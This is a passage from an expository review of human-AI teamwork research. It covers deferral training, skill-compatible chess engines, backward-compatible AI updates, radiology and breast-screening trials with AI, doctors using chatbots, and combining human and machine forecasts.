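Which cases a network gets wrong matters more when the network is too small to fit every case, or when some errors are worse than others. When Wilder and colleagues counted a missed cancer as twice as bad as a false alarm, the largest cancer network gained 1.7% instead of almost nothing. Many of the differences on the cancer task were not statistically significant, because only 127 slides had pathologists' answers.

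In the cancer task, joint training changed where the AI made errors. More than 68% of the pathologists' errors were in a group containing 10% of the slides. Joint training cut the AI's error rate in this group from 29% to zero, but the AI made more errors on slides where pathologists were almost perfect. Overall, joint training reduced loss by 2%.

These results suggest that joint training helps less when a model is large enough to fit the whole task, but a good deferral rule is still useful if the person knows something the model doesn't. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) extends joint training to choosing a course of action, and to teams of several people with different abilities.

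### Helping a weaker partner over many steps

When a task takes many steps, an AI's actions also affect what its partner has to deal with next. A brilliant chess move is little use if the player who takes over cannot see how to follow it up. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) studied this with pairs of chess engines in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*. Each side had a strong engine and a weak one, and a coin toss before each move decided which of them played. The weak engine was Maia, which imitated human players at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site. The usual strong engine was Leela, which plays at a superhuman level.

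Hamade and colleagues built three alternatives to Leela. The first looks two moves ahead and averages over the players who might make them. The second searches ahead as if everyone played like Maia. The third is Leela retrained on tag-team games. The scores below count a draw as half a win.

| Strong engine | Score in a team with Maia, against Leela and Maia | Score alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|
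| Two-move look-ahead | 66.5% | 14.0% |
| Search based on Maia | 56.5% | 0.5% |
| Retrained Leela | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| A second Maia | 7.5% | 0.0% |

All three alternatives were better teammates than Leela despite being much weaker players. The look-ahead engine gave up slightly more of its winning chances per move than Leela did (1.37 percentage points against 1.16), but Maia gave up less when teamed with the look-ahead engine than with Leela (3.37 points per move against 4.21).

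Part of this difference came from setting traps for the opposing Maia, and a doctor and an AI treating a patient have no opponent to trap. Hamade and colleagues separated the two effects by building one version that only helped its partner, which scored 57.0%, and one that only set traps, which scored 62.5%. Helping a partner therefore works, but the 66.5% score overstates how much helping would achieve without an opponent.

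Language models face a similar problem in conversation. In the ChatBench experiment, people often failed to get a correct answer from GPT-4o because they had left out facts it needed. Ordinary training rewards each reply separately, which favors answering at once over asking a question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward each reply by how well the rest of the conversation is likely to go:

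$$\text{reward}(\text{reply}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{score of the whole conversation} \mid \text{conversation so far, reply}\right]$$

They estimate this by having another language model play the user for the next few turns. The score rises with task success and with a language model's rating of how interactive the conversation was, and it falls with length.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, in this way. With simulated users, its accuracy on hard math problems rose from 11.0% to 16.5%, while instructing the original model to ask questions raised it only to 12.5%. On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

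In a study of 201 online workers who wrote documents with an AI's help, those with the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those with the original model. The workers rated their own documents and all of them used an AI, so the study shows that people preferred one assistant to the other, but it did not test augmentation or complementarity.

### How people learn where an AI fails

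The calculations so far assume that the AI's confidence shows when to trust it. People also form expectations of the AI from experience. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this with a game in which online workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Workers earned 4 cents when they accepted correct advice and lost 16 cents when they accepted wrong advice. They could instead choose a "compute" option, which was always right but earned nothing.

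Someone who always accepted the advice would break even on average. To make money, workers had to learn the AI's error boundary, the line between cases it gets right and cases it gets wrong. For example, the AI might fail on every blue square. A worker who knew this could compute the blue squares, accept the rest and earn $3.20 per 100 objects. The correct answers were random, so workers could not learn to judge the objects themselves.

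Bansal and colleagues found that workers learned an AI's error boundary more easily when it involved fewer features and when the AI always failed inside it. For example, if the AI fails on only some blue squares, a few correct answers can convince a worker to trust it on all of them. Two equally accurate AIs can therefore be very different to work with.

A language model's error boundary is much harder to describe than "blue squares". Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, examined how people generalize from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles.

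For most random pairs of questions, seeing one answer did not change people's expectations about the other. BERT, a small language model from 2018, could predict fairly well which pairs did change expectations, with an AUC of 0.81. Its predictions suggest that people revise their expectations more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

People's expectations of what an AI can do can make a better model do worse in use. Suppose one AI can answer only arithmetic questions, and people use it only for those. Another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, and people who have seen it do multivariable calculus trust it with all three kinds of question. If the three kinds are equally common, the more capable AI is right on only two-thirds of the questions people give it, while the less capable one is always right.

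Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight language models from 2023 or earlier. They scored how well people's expectations, as estimated by BERT, matched each model's answers. GPT-4 scored best (0.569 out of 1) when the user would rely on a model at 50% confidence, but worst (0.379) when the user required 99% confidence, just below the small model Alpaca (0.392). Vafa and colleagues conclude that stronger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

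The evidence for that conclusion is weak. All eight scores at the 99% level lie within 0.013 of each other, and they come from a sample of only 500 question pairs. The score is also adjusted for each model's error rate, and at the 99% level it mostly reflects how doubtful people were about the questions a model failed, however few there were. A model with half as many errors could score lower and still mislead people less often. The results do suggest that people were no better at anticipating GPT-4's errors than those of much weaker models.

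### Updates that break expectations

Even a well-learned error boundary can mislead a user after the AI changes. Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor who has learned to trust an AI's predictions about elderly patients. The developer then replaces the AI, which was 95% accurate, with one that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor still trusts the predictions for these patients, so some of them get the wrong care.

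They tested this in the defective-objects game by raising the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85% after 75 of 150 objects. Compared with teams whose AI was not updated, teams did better when the update introduced no new kinds of error and worse when it moved the errors to new kinds of objects.

Suppose none of the new AI's errors involve blue squares, but the worker still computes the answers for blue squares and accepts the AI's answers for everything else. Out of 100 objects, the worker now accepts 65 correct answers and 15 wrong ones and earns $0.20, down from $3.20 before the update. Learning the new boundary would raise this to $3.40. Per 100 objects, the worker therefore gains at most 20 cents from the update but can lose up to $3 while relearning.

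Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both the old and the new AI get right}}{\text{cases that the old AI gets right}}$$

A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors. In the calculation above, the score is 65/80, or 0.81. The score may overstate the harm to an individual user, because new errors do no harm where that user never trusted the AI. A developer with many users can't track all their expectations, so the score counts every new error.

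Ordinary training does nothing to keep the compatibility score high. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000, using data on repeat offending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The larger training set made every classifier better at ranking cases by risk, but the compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. These scores may be unusually low, because most real updates probably change a model less than a 25-fold increase in data does.

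To keep more of the old correct answers, developers can add a penalty for new errors:

$$\text{new loss} = L + \lambda_c \times \mathbb{1}[\text{old AI right}] \times L$$

Each example that the old AI got right then counts 1 + λ_c times as much as the others. With logistic regression, raising λ_c at first improved compatibility with little loss of performance, but reaching very high compatibility reduced performance more. Bansal and colleagues also tried training the new AI to imitate the old one, but the simplest form of imitation copies the old AI's mistakes too.

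A hospital that rents a language model can't add this penalty, but before switching versions it can calculate the compatibility score on past questions with known answers. Because a language model may answer the same question differently each time, the hospital should also run the old version twice. If the old version repeats only 95% of its correct answers, a new version that scores 0.95 is no more disruptive than the old version's own random variation. The hospital should then check where the new errors are, since errors concentrated in a specialty where doctors have stopped checking the model's answers are worse than the same number scattered across specialties.

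### People are costly to record, and they differ and change

Training a model for a team requires records of people's answers as well as the correct answers. Mozannar and Sontag reduced the number of human answers needed by collecting them for only 5,000 of 55,000 training images. They trained a model on those to predict when the person would be wrong, then used its predictions for the other 50,000. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, on the grounds that people tend to make similar mistakes. Neither method helps much if the team's advantage comes from one specialist's unusual skill.

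The records also describe how people behaved before the new AI arrived. A different caseload can change their skills, and their beliefs about the AI change too. A model that relies on people to catch its errors on certain cases becomes dangerous if they start trusting it on those cases, as in the example of the focused model. The developer would have to keep collecting human answers and retraining the model, and each retraining can move the error boundary that people have just learned. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) belongs to newer work on deferral when the available experts vary.

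A model that suits one person may suit another badly. Hamade and colleagues tested this by pairing the look-ahead engine, which was built for a generic player, with 23 engines that each imitated a particular person. It did significantly better than Leela's team in 18 of the 23 pairings, but its median score was 53.3%, far below the 66.5% it achieved with the partner it was built for. With a weak engine that was similar in strength to that partner but very different in style, it scored 44%, worse than Leela's team.

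Tailoring the AI to each user is a remedy that can help some users and hurt others. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty for new errors to individual users. One of its tests treated groups such as wives and unmarried people as the users. In that test, one way of personalizing the penalty improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 72% for one group and worsened it by 21% for another. A developer would need enough data on each user to tell whether personalization would help or hurt.

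## Doctors working with AI

Some of the largest tests of experts working with AI have been in medicine, including trials that follow patients for years. Most of these studies compare doctors who have an AI with doctors who don't, so they can show augmentation but not complementarity.

### Radiologists with an AI's predictions

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested radiologists, an AI, and the two together. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist read some X-rays alone, some with the AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and used only the image.

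Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used a panel of five experienced chest radiologists as their standard. A condition counted as present if the panel, who also saw the history, gave it an average probability above 50%.

The AI had an AUC of 0.85 for telling patients with a condition from those without it, which was better than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that best combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's own estimate would have reached 0.88, so complementarity was possible.

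Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not significantly improve their average accuracy, so they did not achieve even augmentation. They also took 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. They had useful information that the AI lacked, but they could not combine it well with the AI's predictions.

Radiologists' average accuracy stayed flat because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI put the probability of a condition below 20%, since it was usually right that the condition was absent, but less accurate when its prediction fell in the middle of the range.

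Agarwal and colleagues trace the losses to correlation neglect, in which radiologists treat the AI's estimate as independent of their own even though both are based on the same image. Suppose a fifth of patients have a lung infection, and the AI gives one patient a 35% chance of having it. Taken alone, this is evidence of infection, because it is above the usual rate. But suppose the radiologist has already noticed a shadow on the image. The AI's estimate reflects the same shadow, and among patients with that shadow, an estimate of 35% is more common for the healthy than for the infected. The AI's estimate is then evidence against infection, and a radiologist who treats it as an independent opinion will raise their own estimate when they should lower it.

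The researchers estimated that the AI's prediction seemed to point in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. Seeing it increased the radiologists' error in those readings by 4.2 points on a 100-point scale. In another 52.4%, the prediction pointed in the right direction but looked stronger than it was, and error rose by 3.2 points. In the remaining 25.1%, it pointed in the right direction and did not look too strong, and error fell by 9.5 points.

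Radiologists also gave the AI's evidence too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this could not do harm by itself if the radiologists weighed their own evidence correctly. A person who adjusts their assessment too little in the right direction may miss a gain, but any resulting change to their decision will be correct. Underweighting may even have limited the damage from correlation neglect, because it made adjustments in the wrong direction smaller. Training that only encouraged radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make some of their readings worse.

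Since radiologists and the AI did poorly together, the researchers calculated how best to divide the cases between them, as CoDoC does. They assumed that each human reading costs $10. For cloudy patches in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed case costs less than $100. If a missed case costs far more, radiologists should handle about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The most accurate division would reduce errors and save $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient. These figures assume that radiologists would read a selected caseload as well as they read the full one.

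### Which radiologists gain

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) looked at 140 radiologists from the same experiment. Without AI, their average errors across 15 conditions ranged from 6.1 to 14.2 points on a 100-point scale. With AI, one radiologist's error fell by 1.4 points and another's rose by 1.3.

Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists would gain more from AI assistance. When they used all three to sort the radiologists into a group expected to gain more and a group expected to gain less, the first group gained 0.07 points and the second gained 0.09.

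Weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more from AI either. Measuring skill and improvement on the same cases can make it look as if they did, because a radiologist who makes some unlucky errors on the unaided cases will look weak and then seem to improve with AI. When Yu and colleagues used the same cases for both, each extra point of unaided error was associated with about a third of a point more improvement. The relationship was no longer significant when they measured skill on one set of cases and improvement on another. Any study that reports larger gains for weaker doctors needs to check whether they remain when skill and improvement are measured on separate cases.

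Better radiologists generally remained better when everyone had the AI. Similarly, a 2026 meta-analysis, *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, found that junior doctors with AI performed worse than senior doctors with AI. Knowing one's own accuracy does seem to matter. Agarwal and colleagues report that *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) found that radiologists with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from AI.

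The AI's own errors had a much larger effect. Radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average when the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the truth, but rose by 16.8 points when the prediction was off by more than 80. Such large mistakes were rare, but radiologists often failed to recognize them.

### Breast screening with AI

Breast screening programs in many countries have two radiologists read every mammogram, although more than 99% of the women screened do not have cancer. An AI that can identify the clearly normal scans can save radiologists a lot of work, even if it never improves their judgment of the difficult ones.

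The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening. These cancers are often aggressive, and some were visible on the earlier scan.

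| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The result met the trial's goal of showing that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%, but it did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

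The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, but sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so it rises when screening finds more cancers, even if just as many interval cancers appear later. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93). Some of the other extra cancers found with AI would probably have appeared after the two-year follow-up, and others might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up could help to distinguish these two groups.

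MASAI compared two workflows and had no group in which the AI read the scans alone, so it cannot test for complementarity. It also cannot separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks on the images.

### Scans that nobody needs to read

The German PRAIM study gives a better view of what each partner contributed. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. The AI tagged 57% of examinations as normal. If a radiologist cleared a scan that the AI rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed the location of the suspicious area. The radiologist read the scan before seeing any alert, which should reduce anchoring.

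In PRAIM, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (5.7% to 30.8%), and about the same share of women were recalled for more tests. But the study was not randomized. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and they used it more often on examinations the AI had tagged as normal. The raw detection rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without, so more than half of the estimated gain comes from the statistical correction for these choices. The researchers, who included staff of the company that makes the AI, tested the correction by repeating the analysis with a fake intervention. The difference was only 0.8%, but the interval extended about 10 points either way.

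The records of individual examinations don't depend on that correction. In the AI group, the safety net showed 2,233 alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, fewer than half, and 204 of the accepted cases turned out to be cancer. The second reader might have caught some of these cancers anyway. Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations that the AI had tagged as normal, but they recalled 1,905 women to find them, or 95 for every cancer. Among the other examinations, they recalled about six women for every cancer.

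Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Human review of those scans therefore found very few additional cancers and caused many false alarms.

A Spanish trial called AITIC compared this kind of selective automation with standard reading in 31,301 women, using both methods on each woman's scans. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the AI cleared low-risk scans alone, while two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but recalls also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%.

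The extra cancers were found on ordinary mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image of the breast, detection and recalls stayed about the same, while workload fell by 65.5%. Another 2026 paper, *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, pooled earlier studies and found that AI help did not significantly improve radiologists' accuracy on such images. AI can therefore reduce radiologists' workload on a type of scan without making them more accurate at reading it.

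### AI as an independent reader

These trials did not test the AI reading every scan by itself. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography AI on old scans from 115,973 women in the UK. They counted any cancer that doctors found within 39 months, including at the next screening, so even a perfect reader of the images would have missed some.

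| | AI alone | First human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 54.1% | 43.7% |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Women recalled | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Cancers flagged per 1,000 women | 9.3 | 7.5 |

The AI also had higher sensitivity than the final decision of the human readers. Compared with the first reader, it flagged one more cancer for every five or six additional recalls. Whether the AI or the human readers did better depends on how the value of finding a cancer compares with the harm of a false alarm.

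The AI flagged 25% of the women who later had interval cancers, but it marked the exact location of the cancer in only 58% of those flagged cases, or about one in seven of all women with interval cancers. If the AI marks the wrong spot and a doctor finds nothing there, they may still miss the cancer.

Kelly and colleagues also simulated replacing the second human reader with the AI. The human-AI pair flagged 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that the two humans had flagged. The pair flagged 10.2 cancers per 1,000 women, more than the AI alone. But this does not by itself show complementarity, because a team that flags every scan either member finds suspicious always flags at least as many cancers as either member, along with both members' false alarms. The number of cases needing arbitration, a further human decision, rose by 60%, although total reading time fell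 by 32%.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) tested that further step with 22 readers, who arbitrated 8,732 cases from a set of 50,000 women. After arbitration, the workflow with AI was not meaningfully worse than two human readers in either sensitivity or specificity. The arbitrators corrected many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some cancers that doctors had originally found only between screenings or at the next one. Human arbitration therefore reduced unnecessary recalls but lost some of the AI's advantage in detecting cancer.

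People also need to monitor the settings of an AI that reads scans alone. When Kelly and colleagues ran the system on new patients at 12 London sites, without letting it affect their care, it would have recalled 11–12% of women, compared with 4–5% for human first readers. The researchers had set the cutoff using scans from 2016, and the AI gave newer scans higher scores. It still ranked scans by risk as well as before, so a new cutoff lowered its recall rates to 6.7% in one screening service and 10% in the other.

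AI can also direct women to a better test. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, an AI picked out women who had normal mammograms but a high predicted risk of cancer. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the rate of "early detection failure" among those who then had an MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. The AI rated both groups as high-risk, so the comparison measures the benefit of MRI for these women, not whether the AI chose them better than a doctor would have.

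### Doctors with chatbots

Doctors can discuss a whole case with a language model, but this has not reliably made them more accurate than the model alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources. Graders awarded points for the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

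Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and doctors without it 74%, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Its estimated lead over doctors without AI was 16 points, but with so few cases the interval ran from 2 to 30. Radiologists in *The virtual reference radiologist*, a 2023 experiment with GPT-4, also gained little. Their top three diagnoses included the correct one in 75.4% of cases without help and 78.3% with it, which was not a significant difference.

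The solo test in Goh and colleagues' experiment gave the model an advantage. The researchers gave it the full text of each case with a carefully written prompt, while the doctors had to decide what to ask it. Someone had also examined the patient, ordered tests and selected the relevant facts beforehand. The result shows that the doctors made poor use of a strong model, but not that the model could have replaced them in a clinic, where collecting those facts is much of the work.

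The same group got a better result with decisions about treatment and further care. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 doctors worked through five cases, and those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it (interval 2.7 to 10.2). They also spent about two minutes longer on each case. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 0.9 points lower than GPT-4 alone (interval 9.0 lower to 7.2 higher). GPT-4 clearly augmented the doctors, but the experiment was too small to tell whether the doctors improved on the model's answers.

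Changing the workflow can recover some of the loss. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) built a version of GPT that formed its own opinion of a case, compared it with the doctor's, and summarized where they agreed and disagreed. The 70 clinicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they gave their own first, and 75% with the usual reference sources. Asking for both opinions ensures that the model receives the whole case and that the doctor sees every disagreement. Zöller and colleagues' diagnostic collectives also started from separate opinions but used a formula to make the final choice.

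In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI alone scored 90%. Both team scores were lower, though not significantly. The teams did better than doctors using ordinary tools, but showed no sign of complementarity when compared with the AI alone. Many apparent disagreements between medical studies come from whether they compare teams with doctors or with the AI.

The models in all these experiments are years behind those of late 2026. Doctors can add little to stronger models' work on written cases, though they could still contribute by noticing or asking about things the written case leaves out.

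### Getting the facts to the model

Members of the public have even more trouble than doctors in using a chatbot's medical knowledge. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) asked 1,298 people in the UK to read descriptions of medical situations, name a possible condition and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

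Given the full description, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and they were no better than the control group at naming a condition or deciding what to do.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of the conversations, far less often than when they had the full description. This was partly because people left out important symptoms. Many people then failed to include the condition in their final answer, perhaps because the model had listed it among several others. A more knowledgeable model would not necessarily fix either problem. The first problem also arose in ChatBench.

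Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, worked with OpenAI on AI Consult, a tool that checks the clinician's notes in the medical record at several points during a visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice the clinician may want to read, and red for a possible safety problem that the clinician must look at. The clinician still makes every decision but doesn't have to work out when to ask for help or how to word the question.

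*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Some of this improvement may reflect better notes, since the reviewers judged the care from the records and the tool prompts clinicians to fill gaps in them. The study did not test the AI alone, which could not have examined the patients. It provides evidence of augmentation in ordinary care, where the mix of patients is much more natural than in a set of difficult written cases.

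### Training and habit

Penda also spent time persuading clinicians to use the tool. Colleagues coached them, and managers tracked how often they left a red warning unresolved. Among clinicians with the tool, that rate fell from more than a third of visits to about a fifth. The benefit therefore reflects both the software and the coaching, and a clinic that installed only the software might benefit less.

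Instruction before first use may not be enough. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study watched a video, learned how accurate the AI was, studied 50 example X-rays with its predictions, and had to pass a comprehension test before starting. Only 16% of those surveyed afterward thought the AI was inaccurate, yet the radiologists still gave its evidence too little weight and treated it as independent of their own. The training appears not to have taught them how much the AI's evidence overlapped with theirs.

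Doctors do change their behavior over longer periods. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported at first, but only 12% by the second year. Individuals still differed widely, with some rejecting half of the AI's positive findings and others accepting nearly all of them.

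The radiologists' growing agreement with the AI may mean that they learned it was usually right, or that they stopped checking it carefully. An overall rejection rate can't distinguish between these explanations, so the hospital would need to know whether the radiologists still rejected the AI's mistakes while accepting more of its correct findings.

### Measuring patients' health

A more accurate diagnosis helps a patient only if it leads to better treatment, and few studies measure whether it does. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found no change in mortality after the hospital system introduced the AI, even as the number of scans rose by 16% and each radiologist's monthly volume nearly doubled. In Kenya, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult later said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. The difference was not statistically significant.

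These results are weak evidence that AI has no effect on health, because even useful effects on patients are usually small. Most patients recover or die whether or not their doctor uses AI, and an error in the notes often does no lasting harm. If 5% of patients with an illness die and better diagnosis would reduce this to 4.5%, a trial would need about 28,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

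Screening trials face the same problem with interval cancers. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that a larger trial, launched in November 2026, will include nearly 700,000 women over three years. In Kelly and colleagues' UK data, about 2.9 women per 1,000 had an interval cancer. At that rate, a trial that divided 700,000 women evenly between AI and standard screening would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 12% reduction, the size of the difference in MASAI, which was not statistically significant.

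## Forecasting with AI

Studies of forecasting avoid two problems found in the medical studies. The right answer is whatever ends up happening, so no panel of experts has to agree on it, and neither a person nor a model can have seen the answer to a question that is still open. Forecasts are also probabilities, which a formula can combine directly.

The human baseline is strong because many people's forecasts can be pooled. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The probabilities in collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were biased in some highly consequential areas.

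Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. For example, someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect to score 0.21 by answering 70%, but 0.25 by answering 90%.

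Suppose a person and an AI forecast two events, and only the first happens.

| | Person | AI | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event that happens | 80% (score 0.040) | 50% (0.250) | 65% (0.1225) |
| Event that does not | 60% (0.360) | 10% (0.010) | 35% (0.1225) |
| Brier score | 0.200 | 0.130 | 0.1225 |

On each question, the average does worse than the better forecaster. It still beats both forecasters overall, because a different one is better each time. If the AI's forecast gets a weight of *w*, the combined score is

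$$B_{\text{team}} = w\,B_{\text{AI}} + (1-w)\,B_{\text{human}} - w(1-w)\,D$$

where *D* is the average squared difference between the two forecasts, 0.17 here. An equal average beats both partners when *D* is more than twice the gap between their scores. Two equally accurate forecasters who ever disagree will therefore always score better as an average than either does alone.

### From SAGE to chatbots

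IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to test whether people and machines could forecast world events better together. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin et al., 2023) describes one entrant, SAGE. Over eight months, 1,085 people forecast 398 questions and could see the output of statistical models that extrapolate from past data. SAGE then combined the human and machine forecasts, giving more weight to forecasters with better records. The hybrid was more accurate than a human-only baseline, so it achieved augmentation. Because the statistical models need a series of past values, they can help forecast next month's oil price but are little help in forecasting whether a particular minister will resign.

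In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave people a chatbot to consult while they forecast six quantities, such as the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea the following month. One group had GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster, someone consistently among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. Another group had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar events have happened before). The control group had an older, weaker model that was told not to give forecasts. The analysis covered 991 people.

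The good assistant reduced error by 24% compared with the control group, and the deliberately poor one by 28%. The difference between the two was not significant. Without one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, the reductions were 41% and 29%, and the good assistant was significantly better than the poor one.

The poor assistant was sometimes far off. When the researchers asked it directly about the migrants, its estimate was nearly six times the true number, while the good assistant's was 20% too high. People with the poor assistant did about as well on that question as the control group, so they cannot have followed its number closely. Its help on other questions may have come from general knowledge about the topic or from suggesting a number of roughly the right size.

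Schoenegger and colleagues expected weaker forecasters to gain the most from the assistant, but the data did not consistently support this. They had measured skill with only three short questions, too few to identify good forecasters reliably. They also found no consistent sign that using the same assistant made people's forecasts more alike and so worsened the crowd's combined forecast. The experiment mainly compared people using the assistant with people using a weaker chatbot, so it can't establish complementarity.

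### Showing the human forecast to the model

Human forecasts can also improve a model's forecasts. In a separate 2024 paper, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues first found that the median forecast of 12 language models was statistically indistinguishable from that of a human crowd on 31 questions. They then showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human crowd's median forecast and let them revise their own. This improved the models' accuracy by 17–28%, but averaging the human and machine forecasts was even more accurate.

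Language models have similar trouble combining forecasts from other models. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater in which several AI agents search the news and forecast independently. A model that read all their forecasts and chose a final answer did substantially worse than a plain average because it gave outliers too much weight. The system worked better when a supervising agent looked for disagreements and ran new searches to resolve them. A final statistical correction moves the forecasts away from 50%, because language models hedge too much.

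### How much weight the machine earns

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Halawi and colleagues built a system that searched for news and then reasoned about it. Its Brier score was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the crowd on forecasting platforms (lower is better), but a weighted average of the two scored 0.146. If the weights were optimal, the formula above implies that the system received between a fifth and a quarter of the weight.

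Alur and colleagues ran the same kind of test against prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as the crowd's probability. They forecast 322 heavily traded markets at five different dates each. The market scored 0.111 and the AI 0.126 (lower is better). A combination that gave the AI about a third of the weight beat both. If that weight was the best one, the AI's forecasts must have differed from the price by about 21 percentage points (root mean square), and the combination would score about 0.106.

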